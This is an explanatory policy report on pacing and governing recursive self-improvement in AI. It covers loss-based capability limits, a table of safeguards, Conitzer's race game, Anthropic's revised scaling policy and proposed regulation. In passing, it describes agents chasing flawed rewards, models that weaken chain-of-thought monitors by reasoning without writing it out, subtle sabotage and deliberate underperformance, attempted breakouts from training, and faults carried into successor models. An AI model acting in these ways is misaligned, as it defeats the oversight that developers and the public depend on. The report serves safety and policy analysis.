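A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan adds that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning. This could make matters worse, because flawed rewards can teach agents to chase scores.

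These examples are a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but a weaker one against OpenAI's proposal to combine it with other evaluations. Kaplan also wants a combination, but would give more weight to tests of the finished model. His list includes direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor.

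Both proposals also have to deal with a connection between perplexity and monitoring. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with a lower pretraining loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading. If so, a limit on loss would hold back what is weakening today's monitors, which is a good reason to include it. But waiting or refining those monitors would not be enough to get developers past the limit, since each better-trained model would weaken the monitors again. Developers would need monitoring that works when the model writes little, which is presumably why Pachocki names a successor to the current method as the milestone.

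Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. To keep companies from avoiding the limit by relabelling their work, their definition counts doubtful activities as capability research. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but they want to leave room for safety research and outside access to models. Such a limit would also have covered the other models that received most of the chips freed from Astra in August. Its weak point is that somebody has to judge what the chips are being used for, and an agent studying how models learn could be doing safety research, capability research or both.

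Developers can use these measures to decide when to stop and check their safeguards, and even a rough measure can serve that purpose if it errs toward stopping too early. None of the measures shows that the safeguards work. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce shared limits, though OpenAI separately supports mandatory national safety requirements.

### The safeguards in early December 2026

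The table matches the main safeguards to the five questions about readiness. "In use" means that at least one leading developer routinely applies the safeguard to its most capable models, "partial" means that the safeguard has important gaps, and "missing" means that there is no public evidence of a working version. The safeguards in use mostly deal with agents that do something conspicuous. Most of the missing safeguards deal with faults that reach a successor model through work that looks normal, and these safeguards would matter most in a faster loop.

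| Question | Safeguard | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does alignment carry over? | Training that avoids rewarding cheating | In use | OpenAI applies extra controls during RL, but they don't prevent all cheating |
| | The same hidden tests across many generations | Missing | No public results from a line of increasingly capable models |
| Can tests and monitors reveal a failure? | Live monitoring of reasoning and actions | In use | Covers OpenAI's frontier RL runs, evaluations and internal use with tools |
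| | Monitoring that works when a model writes little | Partial | Probes of internal activity exist, but nobody has shown that they can replace readable reasoning |
| | Known detection rates for subtle sabotage | Partial | Results exist for some planted faults, and are poor for deliberate underperformance |
| Can safety research keep pace? | Automated search for remedies to known failures | Partial | Works on small models and on one close successor |
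| | A reliable way to judge research that has no score | Missing | Debate and similar methods are not ready |
| Can people contain and stop the process? | Training without live internet access | In use | OpenAI's rule since the July attack, with repeated attempts to break out |
| | A fast central stop | In use | Within 35 seconds of an order at OpenAI |
| | Removing a faulty model's work from its successors | Missing | No published drill |
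| Will the developer stop? | A wait before a new model works on its successor | Partial | 14 days at Anthropic, with an exemption for safety work |
| | A safety case for each step | Partial | OpenAI has introduced them but has called full rigour an aspiration |
| | Shared limits on capability | Missing | Proposals only, with no agreed measure |

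## Whether a developer would hold back while rivals go on

A developer could have all these safeguards and still skip them if waiting meant falling behind. People often call the race to recursive self-improvement (RSI) a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started full RSI, but each company or country does better for itself by starting. Some people at the FAR.AI event in October disputed the comparison, so Conitzer worked out a simple game to see when it holds.

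### Conitzer's game

Two players each choose whether to start RSI. A player gains 1 from its own RSI and nothing from the other's. Every RSI process also does expected damage *r* to each player. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If only one starts, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*.

| | *r* = 1/4 | *r* = 3/4 | *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1/2 each | −1/2 each | −2 each |
| Only one starts: the starter gets | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
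| Only one starts: the other gets | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

Starting changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. When *r* is 1/4, each player gains 3/4 by starting, so both start. Each ends up with 1/2, which both prefer to nobody starting, so they have no reason to want an agreement.

When *r* is 3/4, a player still gains 1/4 by starting, but the other player loses 3/4. Both start and end up at −1/2, although both would have had 0 if they had held back, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both would like an agreement to hold back, but each would be tempted to break it, so a promise isn't enough. The expected penalty for cheating would have to exceed 1/4. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty itself would have to exceed 1/2, or half of everything a player stood to gain from RSI.

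When *r* is 3/2, a player loses more than it gains by starting. A purely selfish player would hold back without any agreement if it understood the risk, so the useful step is to convince people that the risk is real.

The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only if *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both players are happy to start, and above 1, neither wants to.

### When a second process adds no risk

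The damage may not add up in this way. Perhaps RSI always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process would then add no risk, and a player that starts would get 1 − *r* whether or not the other starts too. With *r* at 3/2, one player's results are:

| | The other starts | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Hold back | −3/2 | 0 |

Each player now does best by making the same choice as the other. Both holding back and both starting are equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this game a Stag Hunt.

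Conitzer illustrates the problem with two tenants who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one tenant's candles are enough to burn the whole house down, so a tenant who expects the other to light candles anyway might as well enjoy some too. He thinks people could end up in this situation if they had always lit tiny candles safely and then only large ones were on sale. AI companies may similarly expect each other to push ahead with RSI because they have always pushed ahead with everything else.

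An agreement is easier to keep in this game because nobody gains by breaking it alone. But each side has to be fairly sure that the other will hold back. If a player believes its rival will start with probability *q*, holding back gives it −3/2 × *q* on average, while starting gives it −1/2. Starting is therefore better once *q* exceeds one third. When *r* is 3, this threshold rises to two thirds, so players who see a greater danger can hold back despite more doubt about each other.

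Conitzer thinks a second process would probably add some damage, but less than the first. If *r* is 3/2, there are still two equilibria as long as the second process adds less than two thirds of the first one's damage. If it adds more than that, holding back is always better.

When a company stops by itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma, its rival still gains by going on, whereas in a Stag Hunt the rival would rather stop too, as long as it can see that the company really has stopped.

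### What the game leaves out

The game treats starting RSI as pressing a button. Conitzer admits that the real decision may be less clear-cut, and that some RSI processes would lead to nothing. An agreement to slow down is harder to define than an agreement not to start. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how to implement it, so opponents attack plans that its supporters don't have.

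The players are also identical, whereas real developers disagree about *r*. A company that believes it is 1/4 has no reason to sign the agreement wanted by a company that believes it is 3/4. Developers may also differ in how careful they are, which is why Scott Alexander wants careful companies to stay in the race.

The game also leaves out the fear of being left behind. Suppose the damage adds up, *r* is 3/2, and a player loses a further 1 if only its rival has RSI, perhaps because the rival gains a military advantage. If the rival starts, a player now loses 5/2 by holding back and 2 by starting. If the rival holds back, a player still loses 1/2 by starting. A game in which both players would have held back now has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both start. The fear could therefore start a race between players who both know that racing is a bad idea.

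### Anthropic's change to its pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 required stricter safeguards for models that passed certain capability levels, and many readers took this as a promise to pause if those safeguards weren't in place. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made the promise depend on competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

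The company now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments, and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers. In the policy itself, the company argues that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

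The old pledge also gave Anthropic an incentive, regardless of what rivals did, not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a very expensive pause, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. And the pledge was never as binding as it seemed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

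These arguments are reasonable, but the new condition would not require any company to stop in a close race, when none has a significant lead and a pause would matter most.

In June Anthropic separately offered to slow down if its global competitors verifiably did the same. That is a sensible strategy in a Stag Hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do too. Tech Trenches called the offer a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

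### Delays without an agreement

Anthropic nevertheless held back on its own several times in 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. He calls the delay of at least six weeks to the next pretraining run "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

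The delay probably does less to slow the loop than its length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress:

| Measure | Typical delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks |
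| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | About 2 months |

By the same modelling, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, and all these figures are very uncertain. The estimate for the legal wait also generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model.

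OpenAI's pauses were different because they followed incidents with its own models and ended within weeks. Both companies have shown that they will accept a short delay while rivals go on. Neither is publicly known to have had to choose between keeping a safeguard and remaining among the leading developers. Investors haven't tested their willingness to delay either. Anthropic's shares were more than 8% higher on the day it announced the delay, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

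### Letting rivals see

If the race is a Stag Hunt, developers mainly need to know what the others are doing. Amodei proposed in September that every frontier company should give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access its employees have. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors work alongside a bank's staff.

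Anthropic committed to giving evaluators full access without waiting for others, and OpenAI then did the same. Evaluators were working inside Anthropic by early December, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But thezvi writes that the companies are not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. This is a serious gap if the protected information includes how a company uses AI in its research, since rivals would most want evaluators to check that.

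In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would set common rules. Industry would fund it and the US government would oversee it, as with FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, but they could later be required to pass before selling them in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan, while Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

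The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李 (2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), which relays a report by The Information. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They aimed to start it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it does not seem to have launched by early December.

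The authority would support testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and define how companies should carry out their voluntary promises. Testing 30 days before release would come too late to control recursive self-improvement, because a model can work on its successor long before then. The work on voluntary promises could matter more if companies promise to wait before using a new model for internal research.

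The White House accord on superintelligence includes more companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei welcomed it but warned that one company breaking its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, InfoCom reports. On that view, restraint by most developers would not be enough to make RSI safe.

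### Making restraint compulsory

Escaping a Prisoner's Dilemma requires changing the payoffs, which a law could do. Amodei's five proposals of 30 November would require companies to assess risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, submit to outside testing, accept embedded evaluators, wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and strengthen safeguards as capabilities grow. Under the proposals, the government could block internal training and use as well as releases. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

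A company could technically comply with a law and change little. thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that a law could define them in a way that a determined company would find hard to game. Lifland accepts that officials would have to make disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is so poor, but still prefers that to letting companies judge the risks of their own work.

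Anthropic had already shown lawmakers a narrower draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). This threshold suits an agent that is about to attack a power grid, but a model that introduces small faults into its successor might never meet it, because no single generation would pose an imminent risk.

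OpenAI also wants compulsory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, sets out its position that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI until it is safe. OpenAI also wants governments to develop common ways to measure progress towards it and agree on when development should slow or stop. Shared measurements would help in either game. A company that can see how much of a rival's research is done by AI has less reason to assume the worst, and regulators need a way to measure violations before they can punish them. OpenAI published its proposals in September and asked Congress to act before adjourning.

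By the end of November, federal legislation had largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses in January and may pass a bill, though the White House could resist it (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). One option is the Sanders and Casar bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

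In the meantime, OpenAI has supported state laws, including California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, and hopes Congress will adopt their common safeguards nationally. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so it applies to research before release. The EU AI Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act limits how fast a developer may run recursive self-improvement.

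### The case against slowing down

InfoCom reports that Trump cites the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, and warns that strict ones could slow American progress. He has vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). This position can be rational in the game. Someone who is sure that China will go ahead expects that holding back alone would lead to the worst result in the table, and that the world would get RSI anyway, from developers whom American officials can't inspect.

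Amodei replies that the United States can slow down and stay ahead if it blocks exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cuts off remote access to data centres, and protects its companies' models and research secrets. The National reports that he has asked Congress to pass three bills on export controls.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that Chinese companies depend on the American ones they are chasing. They learn from released American models and from methods that American companies have already shown to work. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without this help. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, their rivals would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. Limits on research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate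 it.

These estimates leave room for a modest slowdown. Lifland's model predicts that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation by about two months, which would fit within a lead of six or seven months. But Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any plausible lead, so he wants the United States to pause and try to negotiate an international deal. The two positions differ mainly on how long the safety work will take.

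On 25 September the US government announced a US–China channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it doesn't limit either country's research or let either one inspect the other's.

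### Whom the rules would protect

Critics at home suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep others out. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that rules for companies with many lawyers let those companies write the rules and shut out others. He adds that Amodei says much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker quotes both objections.

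OpenAI replies that the requirements should apply only to the few rich laboratories building the most capable models, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) recommends independent standards and audits instead of a regulator controlled by the White House, to reduce the danger of political control.

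An exemption spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it doesn't give them a say in the standards. Three of the strongest developers are designing the Standards Authority, and some people in the industry fear that it will shut out competitors, especially those that publish their models openly. The Authority would be fairer if those competitors helped decide which models count as frontier models.

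The charge is much less convincing against a compulsory wait. Amodei would apply the wait to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so the leading company would have to wait each time it moved ahead, while a company still catching up might not have to wait at all.
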